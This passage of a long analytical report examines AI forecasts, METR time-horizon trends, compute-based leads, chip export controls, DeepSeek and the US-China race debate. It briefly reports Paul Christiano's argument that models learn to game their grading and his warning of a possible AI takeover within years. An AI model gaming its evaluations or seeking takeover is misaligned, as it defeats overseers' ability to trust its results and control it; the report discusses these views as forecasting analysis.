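Kannegieter also objected that GPT-4 lacked some abilities of a competent high-school student. It could not drive a car or be relied on to cite only real court cases, and it got no more than 10% of arithmetic problems right once the numbers had five digits. On ARC, a set of abstract puzzles, the best model scored 43% in July 2024, while people averaged 84%. He concluded that language models match patterns and cannot reason, and that scale alone would not change this within three years.

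That conclusion now looks weak. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model a month later. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* notes that the best score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, rose from about 60% when Aschenbrenner wrote to 94.3% by May 2026. He had predicted that models would master the test within a generation or two.

Kannegieter's narrower claim, that scale alone would not be enough, held up better. The reasoning models needed a new kind of training, which falls under Aschenbrenner's "unhobbling" and outside the Kaplan and Chinchilla formulas. Kannegieter also doubted that models could do the parts of research that require judgement in unfamiliar situations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR tested this in November 2026 by asking models to design new evaluations, and that its staff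 found none of the evaluations useful.

### How have his forecasts done?

Reviewers in 2026 mostly agree that Aschenbrenner predicted technology well and politics much less well. In March, Harris found that infrastructure investment and algorithmic efficiency were ahead of Aschenbrenner's predictions, and that benchmark scores broadly matched them. Agents were improving, but a company could not yet put one straight into a job as a colleague. Harris thought AGI by 2027 had looked implausible six months earlier but had since become more credible.

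There are reasons for some caution about these reviews. Harris discloses that Claude did his grading and Gemini checked it. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* points out that a careful reader of industry analysts could have made several of the successful predictions, and it gives Aschenbrenner credit mainly for committing to dates. Most of the successes also concern inputs and test scores. The forecast that made the essay famous, a model able to do an AI researcher's job, is not due for another year.

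Assessments of another forecast with specific dates changed within nine months, although scaling laws did not. *AI 2027* is a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July, with more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo put it at 75%. In November, the AI Futures Project concluded that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic five months ahead of the scenario.

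### Time horizons

The most closely watched trend in AI now plots ability against the calendar. METR gives agents a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and security, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. For each model it fits a curve of this form:

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

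A model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily replace someone for a working day. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the people METR timed were new to each task, like a newly hired contractor, and that the tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most jobs lack. A model's success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but of the tasks roughly that long, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

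According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the 2020 forecast based on training compute and now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. Cotra concluded that her January forecast was much too conservative.

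The estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test it. In May, METR began warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If horizons started at 12 hours in February 2026 and doubled every four months, a rate that Newsroom America reports, they would reach a month of full-time work, about 167 hours, around May 2027. With the older doubling time of about seven months, they would get there a year later. Combining both doubling times with the ends of METR's interval gives a range from July 2026 to January 2029.

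The trend in METR's time horizons is more secure than any single point on it. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, a possible bias that has not been tested.

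Even if AI's time horizon doubles at a steady rate, the difficulty of the tasks it can complete may also not rise steadily. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each multiple of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

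METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these abilities are also becoming harder to measure. The models kept improving exponentially on some abilities, but lagged on work that takes judgement, such as designing evaluations or scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, so the fastest trend may not carry over to choosing what to research.

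The trend in time horizons is measured against release date rather than compute, so it is not a scaling law. It combines growing compute with better methods, new kinds of training and better tools. The trend would slow if any of these slowed, even if loss kept falling with compute as before.

### What forecasters now rely on

The shortest forecasts of late 2026 rest mainly on evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Three months earlier, the most bullish member of the group had given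 the superhuman researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

Their largest single reason was METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, which they translate into AI making progress 1.7 times faster. Their own model had given such a figure less than a 4% chance by November, even on its most aggressive settings. They then extended several trends:

| What they extended | Superhuman AI researcher |
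|---|---|
| Models' judgement about what to research | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do | Late 2027 |
| Staff's own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| The group's full model, restricted to runs that match METR's 1.7-fold estimate | February 2027 |

The full model still uses compute, predicting coding automation by estimating how much effective compute it requires. But that estimate doesn't come from scaling laws. The group first derived it from time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they came to prefer reports of how much AI speeds up programmers, because they could not say which time horizon, if any, would amount to full automation of coding.

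So the forecast depends heavily on one report about one company, and outsiders can check little of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but it says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

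In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts that Anthropic has sped up but thinks people are reading too much into it. METR studied the automation of AI research, but sceptics have usually doubted the next stage, in which an excellent AI researcher becomes an expert in everything else. That stage may require data from other fields that no amount of AI research can produce. METR's findings therefore give these sceptics little reason to change their view.

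Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, is more alarmed. He told an audience in Toronto in November that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, presents Christiano's predictions as a prominent reaction to METR's report, and adds that Christiano described very rapid progress and a possible takeover within 6 to 12 months in a podcast. Christiano expects danger because training rewards models for scoring well instead of for helping, so they learn to game the grading. This argument would hold whatever the exponent on the loss curve.

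Two founders of DeepMind also gave short timelines that autumn. Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, The Free Press Journal reported in October. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has proposed testing whether one trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. A fall in loss would not show whether a system could pass that test. In November, Shane Legg put the chance of what he calls "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%, according to Digg. Their dates cannot simply be averaged because they are forecasting different things, and a date or probability given without an argument does not strengthen the case from scaling laws.

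### A good forecast is not a law

Aschenbrenner's trend put training compute 1.5 to 2 orders of magnitude above GPT-4's by late 2026. Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch AI knows of, is about 1.4 orders of magnitude above GPT-4, slightly short of the trend. Rough estimates of 10²⁷ FLOP for the newest models would put them about 1.7 above, so his projection was close. But most of the Claude models released in 2026 are less than 0.7 above, and some of those still advanced the frontier because better methods compensated for the smaller increase in compute. Aschenbrenner deserves credit for allowing for this in his essay, but he relied on his judgement about research and investment as much as on any curve.

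If investors had lost interest in AI in 2024, compute would have stopped growing and his forecast would have failed, but the formulas from Kaplan and Hoffmann would be just as accurate. AI could also take over AI research in 2027, through reinforcement learning and better tools, even if larger pre-training runs turned out to bring smaller returns than either team measured.

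## Does a lead in compute give a lead in AI?

If AI is about to take over AI research, it matters a great deal which country's companies automate it first. Since October 2022, the United States has tried to keep China behind by restricting its access to advanced AI chips. The reasoning is that more capable models need more compute, large amounts of compute require advanced chips, and American and allied companies control their supply.

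Scaling laws support the claim that when two developers use the same method, the one with more compute gets a lower loss. The formulas don't include time or competitors, so estimating how long a lead lasts also requires assumptions about how fast compute grows and how quickly the follower adopts the leader's methods.

### From chip sales to chip rental

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first broad controls in October 2022. They covered chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips, because a large training run needs thousands of chips working together. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 with slower connections. In October 2023 BIS dropped the test for connection speed, which brought the H800 under the controls. Nvidia then offered China the H20, which is weaker at training but good at running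 finished models.

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which extended licensing to most of the world. The rule sorted countries into three groups and capped the number of chips that the middle group could import. It also controlled the export of unpublished model weights if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's executive order. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

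The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. In December, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips remained banned, but TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that Chinese companies could still rent time on chips they could not legally buy.

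BIS restricted chip rental in November 2026. Its new rule tightens controls on chip sales to third-party data centres and requires licences for five more countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The rule took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). It treats remote access to powerful chips as an export, according to *SemiAnalysis* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's summary of that research firm's work. Companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access.

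### The same gap in months and in nats

Suppose that the compute in the largest training runs grows g-fold a year, and that a follower always has a k-th as much as the leader. The follower reaches the leader's present level once its own compute has grown k-fold, which takes

lag = ln k / ln g years.

If both sides' compute grows 4.5 times a year, the side with a tenth as much compute lags by ln 10 / ln 4.5, or about a year and a half. If both also adopt methods that reduce the compute needed by a factor of *a* each year, their effective compute grows faster and the lag shrinks. For a *k*-fold disadvantage and compute that grows by a factor of *g* each year, the lag is then ln *k* / ln(*ga*) years.

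| Yearly growth in frontier compute | Yearly saving from shared methods | Lag with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5× | None | 18 months |
| 5× | None | 17 months |
| 5× | 2.7× (Ho's 2024 estimate) | 11 months |
| 5× | 10× (Ho's later guess) | 7 months |

These lags hold only if the follower learns of every improvement immediately and the compute ratio stays at ten. If laboratories can keep their methods secret for a year, the 11-month lag becomes about 15 months. If the leader's compute grows fivefold a year and the follower's only threefold, the 17-month lag grows by nearly four months every year.

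A given chip advantage lasts longer when the frontier advances more slowly. If compute only doubled each year and methods did not improve, a tenfold gap in compute would amount to a lead of more than three years. People who expect very rapid progress should therefore expect the same chip advantage to give a shorter lead, though each month of it would matter more.

A tenfold lead in compute looks small when measured in loss. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses a rounded version of the Chinchilla result, L = 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7. By this formula, a leader's run of 10²⁶ FLOP reaches a loss of 1.80 nats and a follower's run of 10²⁵ FLOP reaches 1.84. The leader's model typically gives the correct token about 1.04 times the probability that the follower's model does. When both sides have ten times more compute, the gap shrinks from 0.043 nats to 0.030,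 although the follower is still the same number of months behind.

A difference of 0.043 nats can still be noticeable in use, since it is about three-quarters of the gap between Gopher and Chinchilla.

### Who gains when methods improve?

Cheaper training helps the leader as well as its rivals, so it may not erode the leader's advantage. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of such savings. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that every developer, including the richest, gets a better model for the same money.

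Pilz and colleagues imagine a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, each with a fixed budget. As efficiency improves, the large investor is the first to build a model with some new ability, followed by the company and then the individual. By the time the others catch up to that ability, the large investor has built more capable models. A dangerous ability would spread in the same way, so the leader's head start gives governments a limited time to prepare.

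The Chinese company DeepSeek illustrates both effects. The March 2025 version of its V3 model, released two years after GPT-4, used about a sixth of GPT-4's training compute but scored 11 points higher on Epoch AI's capability index. OpenAI's o1 was already six points above V3.

The leader keeps its advantage only if better performance remains useful. Pilz and colleagues note that programs for reading handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a better one is hardly more useful. Once the leader reaches such a ceiling, everyone else can catch up. But a slight edge can be very valuable in a contest. For example, a trading firm profits from being slightly faster than its rivals, however fast they all are.

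*Meek Models* argues that diminishing returns will eventually act like a ceiling on language models in general. Gundlach and colleagues compare a "meek" developer, who spends $1,000 on every model, with a leader who starts at $1,000 and spends about 3.6 times more each year. Both get 1.4 times more operations per dollar each year from better chips, and a further factor of 2.8 from better methods. After t years, the gap between their losses is

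0.85 × (3.9^−0.155t − 14^−0.155t) nats.

The leader's advantage peaks at about 0.2 nats after a little over three years and then declines. By the tenth year, the leader is spending about $340 million on a model, and its advantage has fallen to 0.09 nats. With Kaplan's smaller exponent, the peak comes after about ten years instead of three.

On the same assumptions, however, the meek developer takes about 19 years to reach the loss that the leader reached in ten, and the delay keeps growing. The gap in loss shrinks only because there is less and less loss left to remove. Similar loss may not make the two models equally useful. Gundlach and colleagues say their analysis may not apply to reinforcement learning or synthetic data, because those change what a model learns. Their check against real models gave mixed results. Models that were cheap to run were converging on the best ones, but the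 gap between small and large models looked constant or was growing.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same MIT group, proves that the gap between the two developers eventually shrinks to nothing when it is measured by a score with an upper limit. If the score can rise forever, the gap usually persists. In chess, for example, any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so the strongest engine has no advantage left against people, but it can still beat weaker engines.

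METR's time horizon has no upper limit. In the simplest theory Fogelson and colleagues cite, the horizon is inversely proportional to a model's error rate per step. With Chinchilla's exponent, ten times the compute makes the horizon about 1.4 times longer. If the leader has that much more compute, its models can handle 14-hour tasks when the follower's can handle ten-hour ones. Later the figures might be 143 and 100 hours, and both would almost always succeed at a one-hour task.

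Export controls can therefore preserve a lasting advantage in some tasks but only delay rivals in others. Guiding a novice through a key step in making a weapon is a fixed task, so once a rival's model can do it reliably, a better model elsewhere doesn't remove that ability. Success in hacking a network whose defenders also use AI depends more on how the attacker's model compares with the defenders' model, so a lead can continue to matter.

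### Did DeepSeek show that the controls had failed?

In December 2024, DeepSeek reported training V3, a model at about GPT-4's level, for $5.6 million (RAND, *DeepSeek's Lesson*, 2025). It released its reasoning model, R1, in January, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%. If a Chinese company could train such a model so cheaply, perhaps compute mattered less than US policymakers thought.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, replied within days in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, arguing that V3 cost roughly what the normal fall in costs would predict. He guessed that the cost of a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year, so a model equal to the American ones of a year earlier should cost a quarter to a third as much. He judged V3 to be worse than those models by a factor of about two, and therefore considered a cost eight times lower unremarkable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5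 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, not billions.

The $5.6 million also left out most of what DeepSeek spent. The company reportedly had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips (a mixture of H100s, H800s and H20s), worth around $1 billion. Amodei guessed that this was within a factor of two or three of what the big American laboratories had. If these figures are right, DeepSeek's example doesn't show that a laboratory can do without large amounts of compute.

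Amodei competes with DeepSeek and campaigns for export controls, so he benefits from his conclusions, but his cost argument holds up. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 cost about a fifth as much. Ho's slower 2024 estimate of algorithmic progress, combined with Amodei's allowance for V3's lower quality, implies a saving of that size. Amodei is also right that companies have spent their savings on better models instead of buying fewer chips.

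Amodei's defence of the controls themselves is weaker. He wrote that they were never meant to stop China getting tens of thousands of chips, only millions, and that a million might be physically difficult to smuggle. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis now says its data show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. At about 1.25 kilowatts per chip, the power draw of Amazon's H100 cluster, that equals about 1.2 million H100s. If this one firm's estimate is even roughly right, the leak was on the scale that Amodei thought the controls could prevent.

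DeepSeek does undermine the cruder idea that a country's position in AI can be judged by how much compute its training runs use. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3, released a month after R1, took nearly 90 times as much training compute, yet the two scored almost the same on Epoch's index (138.7 for Grok 3 and 139.3 for R1). R1's advantage came largely from being trained to reason, a method OpenAI had announced four months earlier. Soon after a new method appears, a follower that adopts it quickly can produce a model as capable as one trained with much more compute but less use of the method.

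### How far behind are Chinese models?

Several organisations measure the gap between American and Chinese AI by how old an American model is when a Chinese one matches it. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, including some that are not public. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, with closed ones on hacking tasks (described in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*).

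| Measurement | Models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, from 2023 | Chinese and American | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Amodei, January 2025 | DeepSeek-V3 and American | 7–10 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | Open-weight and closed | 4 months on average |
| AISI, reported by Clark, July 2026 | Open-weight and closed, hacking only | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 |

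The choice of tests accounts for much of the disagreement. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro matched American models that were only two months old. CAISI, which chose its tests before seeing any results, put the lag at eight months. V4 Pro scored 97% on a mathematics contest, against 100% for GPT-5.5, but 44% against 78% on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language. A benchmark cannot show a large gap between models that both score near its maximum, as Fogelson's argument implies. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%. Converting that percentage into months requires knowing how fast the score was rising.

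Even a single index can give two estimates of the same lag. The four-month lag for open-weight models corresponds to a gap of 8 points on Epoch AI's index. But Epoch AI says the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months. Both estimates can be right if American companies have recently made larger jumps, which widen the gap in ability without increasing the number of months by which rivals trail.

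In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, the building of what users see on a website. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, reported that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It also failed to take control of the target using any of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, while the best American models succeeded with 20. These tests covered only hacking, but they make it hard to argue that the American lead had disappeared.

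Apart from such swings, the overall lag was about the same in early 2025 and in the spring of 2026. It was steadier than either side of the argument over DeepSeek expected, and it fits the 7 to 11 months in the table of calculated lags. The agreement proves little, because the calculation can be made to fit by changing the assumed rate at which methods improve. An eight-month lag implies a sixfold disadvantage in compute at Ho's 2024 rate and a 14-fold disadvantage at his later guess. Parrack's estimate that the United States has nine times China's AI compute lies between the two. No one knows how long the lag would have been without export controls.

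The next year may be more informative, because the rental rule has just taken effect. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) suggests that the lag could reach nine months, citing a crackdown on distillation as well as the export controls.

### Learning from the leader's answers

Distillation gives a follower some of the benefit of compute that the leader paid for. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report that concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

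According to The Decoder, Kimi K3's uneven results support the accusation. This is plausible because American companies block many requests for help with hacking, which leaves fewer good answers to copy. But Moonshot might simply have concentrated on coding, and a congressional committee investigating Chinese AI is not neutral.

If distillation explains much of the progress, the measured lag understates how far behind Chinese companies would be on their own. Chip controls would address only part of the problem, and American laboratories could do more by watching for customers who collect answers in bulk. A company that relies on copying would find it hard to overtake the model it copies from. But it needs much less compute than the leader to stay a few months behind, and staying that close may be enough to sell its models. CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper to use than the most comparable American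 model on five of seven benchmarks.

### More copies of the same model

A country with nine times as many chips as its rival can run about nine times as many copies of a model, and it keeps this advantage despite diminishing returns and even if the rival has an identical model. The gap in loss between the two countries' models might be only 0.04 nats, while one country has nine AI programmers for every one in the other. Pilz and colleagues similarly argue that a large investor whose models are no longer better can still use its compute for defence, by running more models or running them faster to find attacks.

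Chip controls may therefore matter more for using AI than for training it. If so, the H20 was a strange exception, because it was well suited to running models. Under the rental rule, Chinese companies must divide a limited stock of chips between research and customers. SemiAnalysis expects them to train models in China and serve customers from abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

Extra copies could also lengthen a lead if they do AI research. Under Greenblatt's formula, which Tadepalli uses, nine times the research compute makes methods improve 2.7 times as fast if the number of researchers stays the same, and nine times as fast if AI agents do all the work. Amodei raised a similar possibility when he wrote that a temporary lead might become durable. A durable lead would require the leader to keep its discoveries from spreading.

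## Do scaling laws support a race or a national project?

Some American officials and writers expect that the first country to build very advanced AI will be able to stop everyone else from catching up. If so, an American lead of seven or eight months would matter enormously. They conclude that the United States should race China to AGI, or to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Some also want the government to organise the effort, as it did for the atomic bomb. They often start from the scaling of AI models, but most of the claims they need to prove are about weapons, Chinese intentions and diplomacy.

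### What the race argument assumes

Written out in full, the argument has six premises:

1. Scaling up compute will lead to AI that transforms economic and military power.
2. This will happen soon, perhaps within a few years.
3. The first country to build such AI will gain a decisive advantage over its rivals.
4. China's government is trying to build it first.
5. The country that builds it will be able to control it.
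6. The two countries cannot agree to hold back.

Scaling laws support part of the first premise, because they show that loss keeps falling as compute grows, although nobody knows how low loss must fall to produce transformative AI. They are less useful for predicting when this would happen, which also depends on how fast compute and methods improve. They have no bearing on the other four premises, which involve questions such as what Xi Jinping wants and whether a treaty would hold.

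If someone gives each of the six premises an 80% chance and treats them as independent, the chance that all six are true is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. If scaling laws made the first premise certain, that would rise to 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The premises aren't independent, and a country may have good reasons to compete even if some of them are false, since an advantage can be worth having without being decisive. But someone who finds the loss curves completely convincing would still need to argue for the other five premises.

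### Race talk before the Kaplan paper

Governments began to see AI as a contest before the Kaplan paper was published, so scaling laws can't explain why they did. In July 2017, two and a half years before the paper, China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. That September, Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. The US Congress created a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in August 2018.

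Scaling laws did change how people measured the AI race. China's 2017 plan set its targets in money, including a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030. After 2020, analysts could compare the compute used in training runs. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), compares xAI's Grok 4 with the largest Chinese run of 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which used 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Grok 4 used 33 times as much. By Hoffmann's published formula, that difference in compute lowers loss by about 0.06 nats, roughly the gap between Gopher and Chinchilla. The compute ratio makes the contest look far more lopsided than the difference in loss does, and neither number indicates who would benefit militarily.

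Leopold Aschenbrenner also gave the race a date and a cost by extrapolating the growth of effective compute to 2027 and projecting training clusters that would cost $100 billion and later $1 trillion. Politicians can imagine a crash programme much more easily when they know what to buy and when they need it. Both the date and the costs came from trends in investment and research, so scaling laws contributed mainly by making those trends seem worth extending.

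### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

Aschenbrenner makes the best-known case for a national effort in "The Project", chapter IV of *Situational Awareness*. His argument is mainly a forecast that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects officials to ignore the problem until it is close and then react all at once, as they did with Covid in March 2020.

He expects the AI companies to merge more or less voluntarily, rather than be nationalised outright, and to work with the Defense Department much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power.

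His main reason is security. He believes no company can withstand a full-scale Chinese attempt to steal its model weights without help from American intelligence agencies, and that this alone is almost enough to justify the project. He also argues that a chief executive should not command what may be the most powerful weapon in the world. In his view, courts, elections and military law have long restrained governments, whereas the AI companies' governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested".

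The project would also make it easier to slow down at a dangerous moment. Competing companies might rush through an intelligence explosion because each fears the others, but a merged effort could use part of its lead to work on safety. Finally, only a government could negotiate with other governments. Aschenbrenner would bring close allies into the work, as Roosevelt and Churchill did with nuclear research in 1943, and offer other countries the peaceful benefits if they agreed not to build superintelligence themselves.

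All of these reasons assume that AI will soon be extremely powerful, and scaling laws lend that assumption some support. The reasons also depend on claims about spies, institutions and incentives, which scaling laws do not address. Aschenbrenner admits he is not confident a government project would be competent. The American atomic bomb project started badly. The physicist Enrico Fermi had to wait months for $6,000, and in 1941 an American committee ignored a British report that a bomb was feasible.

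In a June 2024 blog post also titled *Situational Awareness*, Aaronson, who had worked with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, called Aschenbrenner's essay one of the most extraordinary documents he had ever read. Leicht was more sceptical in *Three Notes on ‘Situational Awareness’*. He doubted that the market would reward such rapid progress, and he thought a decisive government response at the right moment was implausible. Companies' spending has since gone against his first doubt, but his second has held up so far, as the leading laboratories were still separate companies in December 2026.

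### The Commission's recommendation

Five months after the essay appeared, the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first of 32 recommendations in the report, which all 12 commissioners approved. Congress had set up the USCC in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China.

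The Commission proposed letting the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also proposed giving AI equipment a "DX rating", which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before any others. These measures look more like a large procurement programme than a secret laboratory. In Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, said he wanted the United States to be the "first mover" and that the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies.

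The recommendation doesn't include a budget, a target date or a plan for controlling the result. Its definition of AGI is also inconsistent, which leaves unclear what standard a government-funded system would have to meet. It covers systems "as good as or better than" humans in every cognitive domain, but then adds that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

Jacob Helberg, another commissioner, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The full report, almost 800 pages long, offers no evidence for his claim, because it discusses AGI only in the passages that recommend racing to it.

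The Commission's priorities have since changed. The top recommendation in its 2025 report was a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. The summary of the 2026 report in Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) describes proposals on chip exports, data, and security checks for Chinese open-weight models. The summary mentions no AGI programme, although Kuiken is now the Commission's vice-chair.

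### Would being first be decisive?

Aschenbrenner (2024) writes that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage" and thinks a lead of months could settle a war. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) reply in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* that the contest has no finish line, unlike the space race, which had the first Moon landing. A country that is ahead in AI has to stay ahead, and it could make a military lead permanent only by using it to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research or threaten the rival into submission. Arbel and Tokson think officials should say so openly if that is what they mean by winning.

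The nuclear comparison supports their point. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from August 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. The monopoly was valuable, but it didn't let the United States dictate terms to the Soviet Union, partly because President Truman was unwilling to start another war to preserve it.

Knowledge about AI also spreads faster than knowledge about bombs. OpenAI kept the method behind o1 secret, but rivals learned from its release that reasoning models worked, and DeepSeek had its own within four months. Arbel and Tokson argue that a leader who speeds up can therefore make its competitors faster too. They acknowledge that some technologies, such as stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, have stayed exclusive for decades because copying them takes factories and practical experience as well as ideas.

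*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* tests this by asking which hard step the United States could stop China from reproducing. It rules out scaffolding, the software that turns a model into an agent, because a few engineers at the writer's start-up built an effective version within months. Advanced chips are much harder to copy, but the government can restrict their export without taking over any laboratory.

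The best argument for a decisive lead is recursive self-improvement, which could let the leader pull further ahead every month. Arbel and Tokson doubt this, partly because scaling laws show "log-linear, not exponential, returns". This is a good reason not to expect too much from adding compute, but it doesn't rule out recursive self-improvement, because the curves assume a fixed method and AI researchers would be changing it. Even an overwhelming lead in research might not be enough in a war, because China, Russia and the United States all have nuclear weapons that cyberattacks cannot easily disable.

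### Is China's government trying to build superintelligence?

Chinese policy documents often use the phrase 通用人工智能, which English translators render as "artificial general intelligence". Luong, a member of the Commission's own staff, explains that it refers to broadly capable AI and doesn't imply a system that rivals the human mind. In the documents, the purpose of this "general AI" is economic development, such as making factories more productive. The State Council's AI+ Initiative of August 2025 sets targets for using AI in science, industry and public services. In Luong's account, China is betting that leadership comes from getting AI used everywhere and improving it through use, rather than from a single breakthrough model. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly describes Chinese developers as racing to make other kinds of progress.

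Luong cites estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google invested at least $350 billion in 2025, while China's main cloud providers invested less than $40 billion. Bank of America's figure for China was higher, at $98 billion. If superintelligence requires enormous training runs, as the scaling argument assumes, a government determined to get there first would want to spend far more. But American export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy, so low spending is weak evidence of what Beijing would do with unrestricted access to chips. Luong leaves open whether China chose its strategy or was forced into it.

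Chinese companies state more ambitious AI goals in public than their government does. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that AGI is the company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, spoke in September 2025 of going beyond AGI to superintelligence. Beijing may be starting to treat advanced models as strategic assets. In November 2026 it proposed rules to restrict exports of frontier AI models, according to the USCC's China Bulletin.

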